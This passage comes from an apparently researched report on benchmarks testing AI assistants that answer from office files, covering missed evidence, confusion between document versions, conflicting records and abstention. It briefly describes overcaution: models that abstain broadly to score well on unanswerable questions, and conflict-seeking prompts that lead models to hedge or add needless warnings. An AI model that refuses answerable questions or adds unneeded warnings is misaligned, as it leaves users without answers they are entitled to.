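The increase from 42 to 77 is the most informative because the same files were available in both cases. The agent's search had missed material that the model could use when it was in the context window. GPT-4o, however, scored 43 with the agent and 39 when it received all the product's files, presumably because it handled long text less well. Choubey and colleagues examined 50 questions that the GPT-4o agent had worked on and found that it tended to rely on the first result and seldom searched further. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, and newer models may search more thoroughly.

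The model can still overlook evidence it has received. Choubey and colleagues reviewed 50 questions on which Gemini scored zero despite having exactly the right documents. In 32 cases the reasoning was wrong, and in 16 the model had used only part of the evidence. On the question about unresolved bugs, for example, it counted reopened bugs but missed those that had never been fixed.

Evidence lost while writing the answer matters more when the set of documents is small. In *WinSyn*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) simulated four workplace projects at Microsoft Research, each with 22 to 25 employees and 127 to 181 emails over three to four months. They tested two agents on 100 questions, both using GPT-5.4. One agent was of the type that had done best on HERB, and the other was adapted from Onyx's open-source research agent.

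Depending on the project, the first agent's answers contained 52% to 67% of the expected content, and the second agent's contained 41% to 45%. Both agents scored between 88% and 93% on a separate measure of whether the retrieved emails supported the claims in an answer. A reader who checked these answers against their sources would have found most claims supported, but would have had no sign that a third or more of the expected content was missing.

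Much of the missing content was in documents the first agent had retrieved. For questions about open tasks, it retrieved all of the relevant emails, but its answers contained only 47% of the expected content. For daily briefings, it retrieved 83% of the emails and included 48% of the content. Its long answers contained 50% of the expected content, compared with 67% for its short ones. The other agent's long answers were also less complete than its short ones, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. Its summary gives 43%, while its breakdown gives 30% for daily briefings and 17% for project reports.

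Some of these omissions may not be errors. A reference answer to "What should I focus on at work today?" is about 13 sentences long, and a sensible colleague might give a shorter one. Sutradhar and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 generate the data, answer the questions and judge the answers, and they acknowledge that this makes the scores less reliable. When they repeated the test with Grok 4.1 Fast answering and Kimi K2.6 judging, the first agent's completeness was between 17% and 33%. Because they changed both models at once, we can't tell whether the answers were worse or the judge was stricter.

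In the same test, the researchers added distracting emails, such as office announcements, messages about a similarly named project, and threads in which somebody makes a mistake and then corrects it. The share of needed emails that the first agent found fell by 21 to 27 percentage points in every project. In the Stripe billing project, it dropped from 60% to 33%.

### Questions the files cannot answer

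EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 20 questions about information that is absent from the archive, although the archive contains related documents. GPT-5.4 recognised that the information was missing in all 20 cases with all three search methods. But 20 questions are too few to show that it rarely invents answers. A system that invented an answer one time in ten would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

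The results are much worse on HERB's 699 unanswerable questions. The agent recognised 23% of them as unanswerable when running on GPT-4o, 64% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6% with o4-mini. GPT-5.4 is a newer model, which may account for much of the difference, but the questions also differ. Choubey and colleagues created HERB's unanswerable questions by applying ordinary templates, such as a request for demo links from competitors' products, to projects in which nobody had discussed the subject.

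A system can also score well on unanswerable questions by abstaining often. GPT-4o without any documents abstained on 89% of HERB's unanswerable questions, more than any system that could search, but it scored only 5 points on the answerable ones. A test should therefore also count how often a system abstains when the answer is in the files. EnterpriseRAG-Bench does not count these abstentions separately, because it treats them as incorrect answers. WinSyn does not test abstention, because all its questions have answers.

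### The public leaderboard

Onyx maintains a ranking of complete products on EnterpriseRAG-Bench. In June 2026, Sun and colleagues ranked Onyx's own product, using GPT-5.4, first at 72.4. OpenClaw followed at 68.2 and OpenAI's file search at 61.0, while Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's search services scored between 42 and 49. GPT-5.4 was the only language model named in the chart, so readers can infer little from the ranking about newer models.

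Onyx wrote the questions, verifies the scores and uses the same page to invite companies to try its software. In a separate 99-question comparison, Onyx's *Benchmarking agentic RAG on workplace questions*, language models rated Onyx's answers above ChatGPT Enterprise's 64% of the time and above Claude Enterprise's 68% of the time. Both rankings are a vendor's claims about its own product, although outsiders can rerun the leaderboard test on the published files.

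The WinSyn results do not support the same ranking. The adapted Onyx agent scored lower overall than the other agent in all four projects, by 1 to 11 points out of 100. Sutradhar and colleagues had replaced Onyx's search engine with an equivalent of their own, so this was not a test of the commercial product. A buyer would learn more by testing several products on a sample of the company's own files, using questions whose supporting documents someone has already identified.

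### What invented files can show

The main advantage of a simulated company is that researchers control the documents. They can add 500,000 documents while keeping the questions and evidence the same, as Wang and colleagues did, or give a model exactly the right files, as Choubey and colleagues did. Neither experiment would be practical in a real archive, where nobody has a full list of the relevant documents. Even EnterpriseRAG-Bench's list may be incomplete, because no one can check half a million documents against every question. Sun and colleagues treat their reference answers as open to correction and plan to revise them in later releases.

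They also compared the simulated files with some of Onyx's real ones. On a scale where 1 means that two documents' vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity between a document and its ten nearest neighbours was 0.83 in both collections, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages. By this measure, a search has to distinguish between equally similar documents in the simulated and real collections. But the simulated documents were more alike across different topics (0.50, compared with 0.36 for the real ones), because language models have trouble producing the odd and peripheral documents that build up in real offices.

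Simulated conversations also stay on topic more than real ones, with fewer misunderstandings and interruptions. Sun and colleagues stored every document as plain text, without embedded tables or nested email replies, so the benchmark does not test the import failures that affect scans, spreadsheets and footnotes. WinSyn contains only emails, with no measurement of how closely they resemble real ones.

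All three simulations describe technology companies or software teams, and the researchers chose how many questions of each kind to include. If exhaustive questions made up half of EnterpriseRAG-Bench instead of 4%, the overall share of correct answers with keyword search would fall from 69% to about 55%. The share of such questions in a real office is unknown, so none of these percentages can be treated as a workplace error rate.

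## Successive versions and yearly reports: answers taken from the wrong document

A policy and its successor share most of their wording, so an assistant can find the right policy but answer from the wrong version. It can also confuse yearly reports, because a department's financial statements for 2022 and 2023 have the same headings and line items and differ mainly in their figures.

### Why old and new versions rank alike

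*Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". A question about the policy has nearly the same cosine similarity to both versions.

Counting words shows why. Suppose the old version reads "Employees may take 30 days of parental leave" and the new one has "60" in place of "30". The question is "How many days of parental leave may employees take?" It has nine words and shares seven of them with each eight-word sentence. If every word counts equally, the cosine is

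7 / √(9 × 8) ≈ 0.82

for both versions. The only word that differs is the number, and the question doesn't contain it because the number is what the person wants to know.

Embeddings rarely give two versions of a passage exactly the same score. If the passages have vectors d₁ and d₂ of length 1 and the query has vector q, the scores differ by q · (d₁ − d₂), which is small when d₁ and d₂ are close together. This small difference may not favour the valid version, since neither passage shows which one replaced the other.

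Keyword search also returns current and outdated documents about equally often when the revisions are real. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and collected facts that had changed, with the old and new wording. They then put 10,000 questions to a collection that held both current and earlier versions of the articles. Keyword search placed a current document among its top five results for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4%.

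Giving newer documents a higher score can remove current documents from the top results as well as outdated ones. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five fell to 49.5%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70.2%. The higher score applies to every recent document, including those on other subjects, and these can displace the document with the answer.

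Preferring the newest version is also wrong when the question is about the past. An employee who took leave in March 2024 needs the rule that applied then, which may date from January 2023 and never mention 2024. Xu tested questions about current and past rules on 60 invented company rules, each in four versions with different numbers, using a search that matched words and did not use embeddings. For questions about the current rule, the search ranked the right version first in 30 of 60 cases and a superseded version first in 21. For questions about a past date, it ranked the right version first in 1 of 60.

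Xu then combined similarity with a score for time. A version that was not valid on the date in question received almost no credit, and a valid one received

2^(−age/30),

with its age in days, so that the credit halved every 30 days. The search now got 43 of the 60 questions about past dates right. On the current rules it was right 36 times and chose a superseded version only four times. In the other 20 cases it chose something else, probably in part because Xu had planted recent chat messages with wrong numbers, and the time score favours recent text.

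The test is small, and the result of one correct answer in 60 seems to come from how Xu built it. Picking one of the four versions at random would have given about 15 correct answers. The improvement also depended on a record of when each version was valid, which a real folder may not have.

### VersionRAG and its map of versions

Huwiler and colleagues give an example from Node.js, which is software for running JavaScript programs outside a web browser. The question is how stable the function assert.CallTracker is in version 15.14.0. The search also returns a passage from version 16.20.2 that marks the function as deprecated, a warning to programmers to stop using it. The earlier versions list it as experimental or stable.

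Another question is which version removed a certain function. Plain retrieval finds several warnings that the function is deprecated, but no statement that it was removed. The evidence of removal is an entry that appears in one version and not in the next, and a search for similar text cannot return a missing entry.

Huwiler and colleagues designed VersionRAG for three kinds of question:

- what a particular version contains
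- which versions exist
- what changed between versions

Before anyone asks a question, a language model reads the first pages of each file and extracts the document's title, version and type. The software groups the versions of each document, puts them in order, and labels every chunk with its version. It then records the changes between versions. The model takes these from the project's changelog, a list of changes in each release, if the project publishes one. Otherwise, a program compares consecutive versions line by line and the model describes the differences in words, so that a search can find a description of, for example, a removed function.

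The software stores all this as a graph, or network of linked records, with five levels: categories, documents, versions, chunks and changes. A language model identifies which of the three kinds each question is and extracts any document name and version number. For a question about content, the software runs an ordinary embedding search, which can be limited to chunks from the requested version. For a list of versions, it follows the links in the graph. For a question about a change, it either follows links or searches the descriptions of changes. Plain retrieval looks for the chunk that best fits the question, while VersionRAG also takes the version into account.

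The test had 100 questions about 34 files totalling more than 700 pages. The files were changelogs for Apache Spark and Bootstrap, two other software projects, and documentation for two parts of Node.js. Huwiler and colleagues compared VersionRAG with two baselines. Plain retrieval passed the five most similar chunks to the model. GraphRAG used a language model to extract names and relationships from the text and link them, but did not record which version follows which. GPT-4.1 judged the answers, and a person reviewed the judgements.

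| Language model | Plain retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 58% | 64% | 90% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 53% | 57% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 43% | 55% |

The abstract gives 58% as plain retrieval's accuracy on version-sensitive questions, but that figure covers all 100 questions, 40 of which do not depend on the version. In the scores by category with DeepSeek-R1, plain retrieval got 35 of those 40 right and VersionRAG got 36. On the 60 version-sensitive questions, plain retrieval got 23 right (38%, well below the reported 58%) and VersionRAG got 54 (90%). Nearly all of VersionRAG's gain therefore comes from the version-sensitive questions it was designed for.

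Even VersionRAG found only six of the ten changes that no changelog mentioned. The two baselines found one at most.

The comparison leaves out a simpler alternative, a plain search restricted to the version named in the question. VersionRAG uses such a filter for questions about content, and it answered all 20 of the version-specific ones correctly, compared with 11 for plain retrieval. The filter alone might have produced much of that gain. It would not have helped with unlisted changes, because the software has to compare versions beforehand to find them.

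Each category had only 10 or 20 questions, so a single answer changes the category's score by 10 or 5 percentage points. All three language models are old or small by the standards of 2026. The method's accuracy also depends on the model that runs it. DeepSeek-R1 recognised the kind of question 92% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 76%. A misclassified question goes to the wrong kind of search. When DeepSeek-R1 built the graph but Llama handled the questions, accuracy was 68%.

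VersionRAG requires the version to appear in a file's first pages and the structure to stay similar from one version to the next. Huwiler and colleagues warn that indexing may fail if the version is only in the filename, or if a project uses dates or code names instead of version numbers. The system also cannot work out which version was current at a given time, such as the third quarter of 2023.

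The supply folder with order 417 would cause more trouble, because a line-by-line comparison of the short amendment with the contract would show almost everything as changed. Huwiler and colleagues did not test legal documents with amendments.

### The right document among similar ones

Better retrieval raises the chance that the right version reaches the model, but similar documents often arrive with it. Seekr, a company that sells AI software, tested what happens then, as Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reported in the trade press. It put 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements to two language models under three conditions:

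| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

In the second condition, the correct statement was always present, so retrieval could not have caused the errors. Llama answered 68 questions correctly, down from 76, and Qwen answered 70, down from 74. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and found that the models sometimes relied on a plausible statement from another year.

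A net loss of four answers could be chance. Suppose four questions changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right. If the extra statements had no effect, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 12.5% under a sign test. For Llama's eight questions, the same calculation gives less than 1%. Any changes from wrong to right would raise both probabilities.

Accuracy fell much further in the third condition, which Seekr attributes mostly to retrieval selecting the wrong statement. The percentages count only questions that the models answered, and Sugue does not report how many they declined, so the share of all 80 questions answered correctly may be even lower. Both models date from 2024, and Seekr has a commercial interest in customers checking the sources of their answers. The study is better evidence that this kind of confusion occurs than of how often it occurs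 in current products.

Ouyang and colleagues measured the same effect on many more questions, also with models from 2024. Each model received three passages, one of which contained the current answer. In some tests, the other two were distracting passages, which resembled the question but did not answer it. In the rest, one was a distracting passage and the other was outdated.

| Language model | With two distracting passages | With one outdated and one distracting passage |
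|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% correct, 4.3% wrong | 81.1% correct, 14.1% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% correct, 4.9% wrong | 66.9% correct, 18.7% wrong |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% correct, 4.1% wrong | 54.5% correct, 19.9% wrong |

In the remaining cases the model expressed uncertainty. Adding more distracting passages had little effect, and with six, the largest model still answered 92.6% of the questions correctly. An outdated passage is more harmful because it contains a complete answer of the right kind, such as the name of last season's coach for a question about the current one.

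The models had been given today's date and the date of each passage, and told to prefer the most current information, so missing dates do not explain the errors. The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but differently across models. Given only the current and the outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B was right 90.1% of the time when the newer one came first and 75.1% when it came second. Qwen 2.5 7B did better when the newer passage came second (70.0%) than when it came first (42.1%). Arranging passages to suit one model could therefore make another less accurate.

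A model may still use a passage that it recognises as outdated. Ouyang and colleagues checked separately whether each model could tell which passage was current and which was outdated. When Llama 3.1 70B classified both correctly, 93.2% of its answers were right. When it recognised the outdated passage but not the current one, 52.4% were right and 35.9% were wrong.

### Amendments in full view

The best available test of whether reading entire documents solves the version problem uses customs rules. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) presents this benchmark, called TIDE, which draws on 644 official documents that Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. A language model wrote 3,050 questions about them, and two experts rated about 95% of the questions and answers as factually correct.

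These documents resemble a contract with amendments more than software manuals do. A new order specifies the rule it changes and the date the change takes effect, and the old rule remains correct for the period before that. Suppose the duty on a product was 10% from July 2015, 15% from July 2019 and 5% from July 2022. To answer a question about the rate three years after August 2017, the model has to work out that the date is August 2020 and choose the latest order that had taken effect by then. The answer is 15%, which is neither the first rate nor the current one.

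Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 and 2026 under three conditions. The best average across the eight question types was 35.4% when the models answered from memory, 58.1% when they had about ten clauses found by embedding search, and 68.5% when they had the full documents from which each question had been written.

Every model did better on average with full documents than with retrieval, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The advantage depended heavily on the type of question, as the scores for GPT-5.2 show:

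| Task | Retrieved clauses | Full documents |
|---|---|---|
| Find a value set by one named order | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| Judge whether a statement about a rule is accurate | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Give the value in force on a stated date | 66.7% | 75.3% |
| Work out a date, then give the value in force | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Put several orders in sequence | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Answer correctly despite a wrong version in the question | 21.5% | 26.7% |

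The first two tasks each need only a single clause, and retrieval did slightly better on them than reading the full documents. When judging statements, all nine models scored higher with retrieved clauses, perhaps because there was less surrounding text. No single clause gives the order of several amendments, so a model cannot reconstruct it if retrieval misses an amendment. Reading the full documents helped most on this task.

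Long context does not remove the problem, however. Even with the right documents in its context window, GPT-5.2 gave the wrong value or date for about a quarter of the questions with a stated date. When models had to work out the date first, the best score was 68.0%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test was also easier than working with most real folders, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant documents, while a person who loads a whole folder gives the model many other files as well.

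The last row of the table covers questions that include a false statement about the rule. None of the nine models scored above 27.6%, even though the correct text was in the same prompt. In the retrieval condition, the researchers placed the correct clauses above the false statement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 14.7% with full documents and 22.1% with retrieved clauses. The purchasing manager could introduce a false statement herself by asking, "The contract gives 30 days' notice, so when must I cancel order 417?" The assistant might calculate a date from the 30 days without mentioning the amendment.

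Models were also better at noticing an error than at correcting it. When given full documents and a statement with one altered detail, they flagged 91% of the statements as wrong on average, but scored 49% on identifying and correcting the detail. An assistant may therefore warn a user that a rate looks wrong and then give another wrong rate.

For most tasks, an answer has to match the reference answer in meaning and in every date, so a correct duty rate with the wrong effective date scores zero. This strictness is reasonable for customs law, but it makes the scores lower than a count of correct rates would be. The documents also mix Bangla and English, and nearly all use two calendars, difficulties that an English contract would not have. Three language models judged most of the answers, and two experts who re-scored answers agreed with them 94% of the time.

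### Figures that later reports revise

A yearly report can contain a correct figure for the wrong year, or a figure for the right year that a later report corrects. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the data and AI company Databricks, includes the second difficulty. Its 133 questions concern the Treasury Bulletin, a collection of US government financial statistics published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Later issues often revise earlier figures, so the final figure for a month in 1954 may be in an issue from 1955.

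The archive has 89,000 pages, too many for a model to read at once. Anthropic limits Claude Opus 4.6 to 600 PDF pages per request, enough for three to six bulletins of 100 to 200 pages each. Databricks tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that could search the files repeatedly. With the newest models of March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview), the agents answered 34.1% of the questions correctly on average, and none reached 50%. Without the archive, the same models scored below 5% from memory and below 12% with web access.

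These results cover all kinds of error, including misread scans and faulty arithmetic, so they do not show how often an agent used an unrevised figure. Pages from before 1996 are scans of printed documents, and many tables have nested headings and long footnotes. Databricks reports that its software for converting pages into structured text improved the agents' scores by 16.1% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 34% to about 40%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that poor text extraction is only part of the difficulty. Models released since March may do better.

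Most of the questions do not seem to require combining many bulletins. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists the bulletins that hold the answers to 100 of the questions. Of the first 31, 25 need only one bulletin, and the most demanding needs the March issues from 1985 through 1988. An agent may still have to check several bulletins to find the one with the right figure.

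A search can find the right report and still miss the right page or chunk within it. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) found this in *Measuring and Closing the Retrieval Gap in Financial Question Answering*, which measured document, page and chunk retrieval separately. A long financial report can have several tables with similar labels, for instance one for the whole company and another for a single division.

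An assistant can also get the right number from the wrong place. *FinRank* (Mansouri, Saad and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' filings with the SEC, the US financial regulator, repeat similar facts across sections and reporting periods. An analyst might ask for a company's 2024 revenue as first reported, and the assistant might take the figure from the comparison column of the 2025 report. The answer will be correct, and will pass a test that checks only numbers, unless the company has restated its 2024 revenue. *FinRank* therefore requires systems to identify evidence for the right company, period and context.

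Developers can warn an agent about revisions. Other researchers now test their agents on *OfficeQA Pro*, and *Muted Distillation* (2026) instructs one such agent to use the most up-to-date revision unless the question specifies a date or document, and not to rely on the first matching value. But the agent can follow this advice only if it searches the right issues. The sample search in the instructions covers only the 1954 bulletins, so it would miss a correction to a 1954 figure that the Treasury published the following year.

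## A project workspace with scattered corrections: answers from conflicting records

Corrections within an office are often less formal than those in software manuals, which have version numbers, or customs orders, which name the rule they change. For example, someone points out in a chat that a figure in a report is wrong, a colleague updates the tracking table the next day, and nobody changes the slides. The workspace then contains several values for the same fact, without the version labels that a system such as VersionRAG needs.

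*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on simulated workspaces of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but even with 50 retrieved records it correctly answered only a little over half of the questions about conflicting records.

### Thirty simulated projects

The workspace contains 30 projects and 7,140 records, each a single item such as a chat message, an email, a slide, a PDF page or an entry in the shared notes and tables app Notion. Slack messages make up 59% of the records, and 1,415 records are images or pages that the model has to read visually.

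Lee and colleagues based each project on a real publication, such as the UK Battery Strategy or a study of coral survival. A language model then turned the contents into a week's work at an invented company, including mistakes as well as results. Typically, an employee shares a wrong figure, a colleague notices, and somebody posts the right one. The wrong record stays in the workspace, along with earlier versions of reports.

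Of the 1,613 questions, 1,102 concern facts on which the records agree, 424 concern conflicting records, and 87 have no answer in the workspace. A language model wrote most of the questions and checked them against the project's records. The researchers then reviewed 100 questions by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. They accepted all 50 that the model had accepted, and 21 of the 50 it had rejected. The check was therefore strict, and most of the questions that passed it are probably sound.

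### The value that applies now and the value that applied before

Half of the 424 questions about conflicting records are about conflicts between sources, and the other half are about an earlier state of a record. In one example of a conflict between sources, a draft report gives 1.4% as the yearly growth of potential GDP from 2025 to 2055. In a Notion table, 1.4% is the rate for the final decade only, and the rate for the whole period is 1.7%. Someone also points out the error in a Slack message. The assistant has to say which figure should replace the one in the draft, and the correct answer is 1.7%. For some questions, the assistant only has to find the disagreement, for example by naming the entry on which a table and an image differ.

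Questions about an earlier state concern what a record showed at a particular time or before a particular change. The newest value is usually the wrong answer to these questions, as it is for the questions about past rules in Xu's test.

EnterpriseRAG-Bench also contains altered copies of documents, but it counts only the current value as correct. A system could therefore do well on its conflict questions by always finding the latest version, yet fail when someone asks about an earlier value.

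### An interview count and a moved deadline

Lee and colleagues describe two wrong answers in detail, one of which involves four similar numbers. An interview count first appeared as 43, and a revised memo corrected it to 34. The same memo added a new row of evidence with a value of 23, and a Notion entry showed 32 until somebody updated it. The question asked for the value in the new row, 23, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, the corrected interview count.

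The number 34 was correct and up to date, but it belonged to a different item. Preferring the newest document would not have prevented the mistake, because the revised memo contains both 34 and 23. A citation to that memo would also have looked sound unless the reader checked which row the number came from.

The other example is a deadline that a team moved from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00. Both times remained in the conversation. The model correctly gave the new deadline when asked for the current one, but gave it again when asked for the deadline immediately before the change. That answer would have misled someone checking whether the team had missed its original deadline.

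If retrieval had given the model both times, the model reasoned incorrectly. If retrieval had given it only the later time, the model lacked the evidence and should have abstained.

### How much retrieval contributes to the errors

For each question, an embedding search picked a fixed number of records from all 30 projects, and the model received them in order of date. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose steeply with the number of records:

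| Records retrieved | Evidence recall | All questions correct | Cross-source conflicts correct | Earlier states correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.3% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| 50 | 57.0% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| 100 | 64.8% | 75.9% | not reported | not reported |

With 100 records and a larger embedding model, recall reached 67.3% and overall accuracy 77.2%.

Poor reasoning alone cannot explain the low scores in the first row, because the search found only 41.3% of the evidence when it returned ten records. With ten records, the model got 67.5% of the questions about earlier states wrong. When the same model received 50, that share fell by 23.6 percentage points, or about a third. Errors on cross-source conflicts fell by about 30%. The remaining errors could come from the search or the reasoning, since the search still missed more than 40% of the evidence.

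GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was about 11 points higher than its evidence recall in all three rows. Accuracy can exceed recall because several records can contain the same fact, but Lee and colleagues counted only one sufficient set of records per question. The steady gap suggests that this model's accuracy depended heavily on what the search found. Weaker models benefited less from better retrieval. When the number of records rose from 50 to 100, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-2B fell from 25.0% to 22.2%.

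Questions were also harder when the evidence was in several records. With ten retrieved records, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.3% on questions that needed one text record and 51.5% on those that needed several. When the evidence was in images, the scores were 52.9% and 27.5%. Questions about conflicts between sources need 2.2 records on average and those about an earlier state need 2.9, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the other answerable types. Conflict questions would therefore probably have lower scores even if the conflicts themselves caused no difficulty.

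To measure reasoning separately, researchers would have to give each model exactly the records a question needs, as Choubey and colleagues did with HERB. Lee and colleagues report no such run for the ten models. To check the questions while preparing the benchmark, they had a language model answer each one from its supporting records alone, but they published no score.

Another useful test would be to give the model a whole project. The average project has about 89,000 tokens, which fits easily in a million-token context window. A team that keeps one project in one folder may therefore avoid much of the accuracy loss from retrieval, although GPT-5.2 still made many mistakes on customs rules when given the full documents.

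### A tested model as the judge

GPT-5.6 Luna, a related OpenAI model, judged which answers were correct. It was also one of the ten models tested and came second overall. It compared each answer with a reference answer, which limits possible favouritism, but Lee and colleagues report no comparison of its judgements with human ones.

The scores by task are a reason for some caution about the ranking. With ten records, GPT-5.6 Sol answered about 82 more questions correctly than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. About 56 of these were interpretation questions, which ask for a conclusion or an assessment of a claim and leave the judge more discretion than questions about a date or a number. On questions that ask for a stated fact, the two models were almost level (67.5% and 67.9%). With 50 records, interpretation questions again accounted for about two thirds of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol may interpret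 evidence better, or the judge may favor answers written in a style similar to its own. Ruling out the second explanation would require a judge from another company.

The possible bias matters less for the comparison between 10 and 50 records, because the same judge marked the same model in both cases.

### When the records do not settle the question

GPT-5.6 Sol was not the best model at abstention, although the instructions told every model to say when the records did not establish an answer. These are the shares of the 87 unanswerable questions that six of the models recognised:

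| Model | With 10 records | With 50 records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.9% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.2% | 67.8% |

On the 87 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 76 with ten records and 65 with 50. Six of the ten models did worse with more records and four did better. With so few questions, a score of 75% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

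The drop may have occurred because Lee and colleagues made some of these questions by changing a name or a condition in an answerable question so that the records no longer contained the answer. In the supply folder, this would be like asking about order 471, which does not exist, instead of order 417. A larger set of records is more likely to include the facts about order 417, and a model may use them by mistake. GPT-5.4 recognised all 20 unanswerable questions in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, but those questions may have been easier.

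As with HERB, a high score on unanswerable questions may only mean that a model abstains often. With ten records, much of the evidence for the answerable questions was also missing, so abstaining would often have been honest. But the judge had to mark every refusal of an answerable question as wrong. Lee and colleagues do not report how many of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were abstentions and how many were false statements, which would usually do the user more harm.

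The cost of an error can be built into the score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has a probability p of being right gains p − c(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong notice period does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. MMEnterprise-Bench doesn't penalize wrong answers to its answerable questions, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A company that chose an assistant by overall accuracy could end up with one that guesses too readily.

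### Prompting models to report disagreement

An assistant could tell the user whenever records disagree, but users would tire of hearing about every old figure still in the folder. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines different responses for different kinds of disagreement. Its dataset contains 458 questions, with an average of about nine web search results each. Two annotators labelled how each question's results were related, and a third reviewed the labels.

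The researchers tested several prompts but did not train any model to handle conflicts. An ordinary prompt asked the model to answer from the search results. In a two-step version, the model first identified the kind of disagreement and then used its own classification when writing the answer. The table gives the share of responses that took the expected form, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode turned on:

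| Relation between the sources | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Two-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict (161 questions) | Answer directly | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Different answers that can all be true (115) | Combine them | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings (115) | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% |
| Outdated or false information (67) | Give the current, correct answer | 74.2% | 75.8% |

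The two-step prompt doubled the score where the sources really disagreed. With the ordinary prompt, the model had often presented only one view or favoured one side. Where the sources agreed, the two-step prompt lowered the score slightly. Cattan and colleagues found that models often hedged or listed several answers when one answer was correct, so prompting a model to look for conflicts may add unnecessary warnings.

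Across six models, the two-step prompt raised the average score by 9 points. A prompt that combined both steps in one response raised it by 5.5 points according to the paper's text, although the figures in its table average 6.8. Telling the models which kind of conflict each question involved raised it by 24 points. The models could therefore usually write a suitable response but had trouble recognising which one was needed. The best of the five models tested on classification identified 65.3% of the conflict types correctly.

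A language model judged the form of the responses, and its judgements matched people's on 89 of 100 examples. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may detect conflicts more reliably. Public web pages also differ from office records, which have authors, signatures and a history of changes that can help settle a disagreement.

The four rows in the table do not cover the moved deadline. For outdated information, the model is expected to give the latest value and perhaps mention older ones. That works only when the user asks about the current deadline, not the previous one. A prompt for office records would also have to make the model check which point in time the user is asking about.

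### Giving some files more weight

An assistant might avoid reporting needless conflicts if it could give more weight to reliable files. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) tested a method that weighs files while the model writes its answer, in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Their benchmark, DRQA, has 568 questions about invented company facts, so a model cannot answer from memory.

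With each question, the model receives either five or ten files. A set of five contains one correct file, one with a false answer, one with an outdated answer, and two irrelevant files. The outdated file reads as if it were current, and only its date shows otherwise. The false file contains hints such as "pretty sure" or "preliminary findings", but nothing labels it as wrong.

The method calculates two scores for each file. To obtain the first, q, it asks the model whether the file contains enough information to answer the question, and measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". The second, c, is high when the model is confident about the next token after reading that file alone. Both range from 0 to 1, and the method adds them:

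s = q + c.

At each step, it selects the file with the highest total and the file with the lowest. A language model normally gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to appear in the answer. The method adjusts these logits with

z = z_all + (s_high − s_low)(z_high − z_low).

Here z_all is the token's logit when the model has all the files, z_high is its logit with only the highest-scoring file, and z_low is its logit with only the lowest-scoring file.

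The numbers in this example of the moved deadline are invented. With all the files, the model ranks 1 September slightly above 2 September, with logits of 2.0 and 1.8. The message with the new deadline has a total of 1.7 and an irrelevant message about lunch has 0.6, a difference of 1.1. From the deadline message alone, the model gives 2 September a logit of 3.0 and 1 September 1.0. From the lunch message alone, it gives both dates 1.0. The adjusted logit for 2 September is 1.8 + 1.1 × (3.0 − 1.0) = 4.0, while 1 September stays at 2.0, so the model now answers 2 September.

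But the older message also contains a complete deadline, so it could score as highly as the new one. The method would then favour 1 September if the model were slightly more confident after reading the older message. The method measures whether a file appears to answer the question, not whether the file is current or reliable, so an unsigned draft with a clear notice clause would do well on both scores.

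The gains were correspondingly small. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 17.8% to 21.5% with five files and from 10.6% to 13.0% with ten. The researchers tested only small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The method also took about four times as long as ordinary answering with five files and nearly five times as long with ten, because the model has to process each file separately as well as all of them together.

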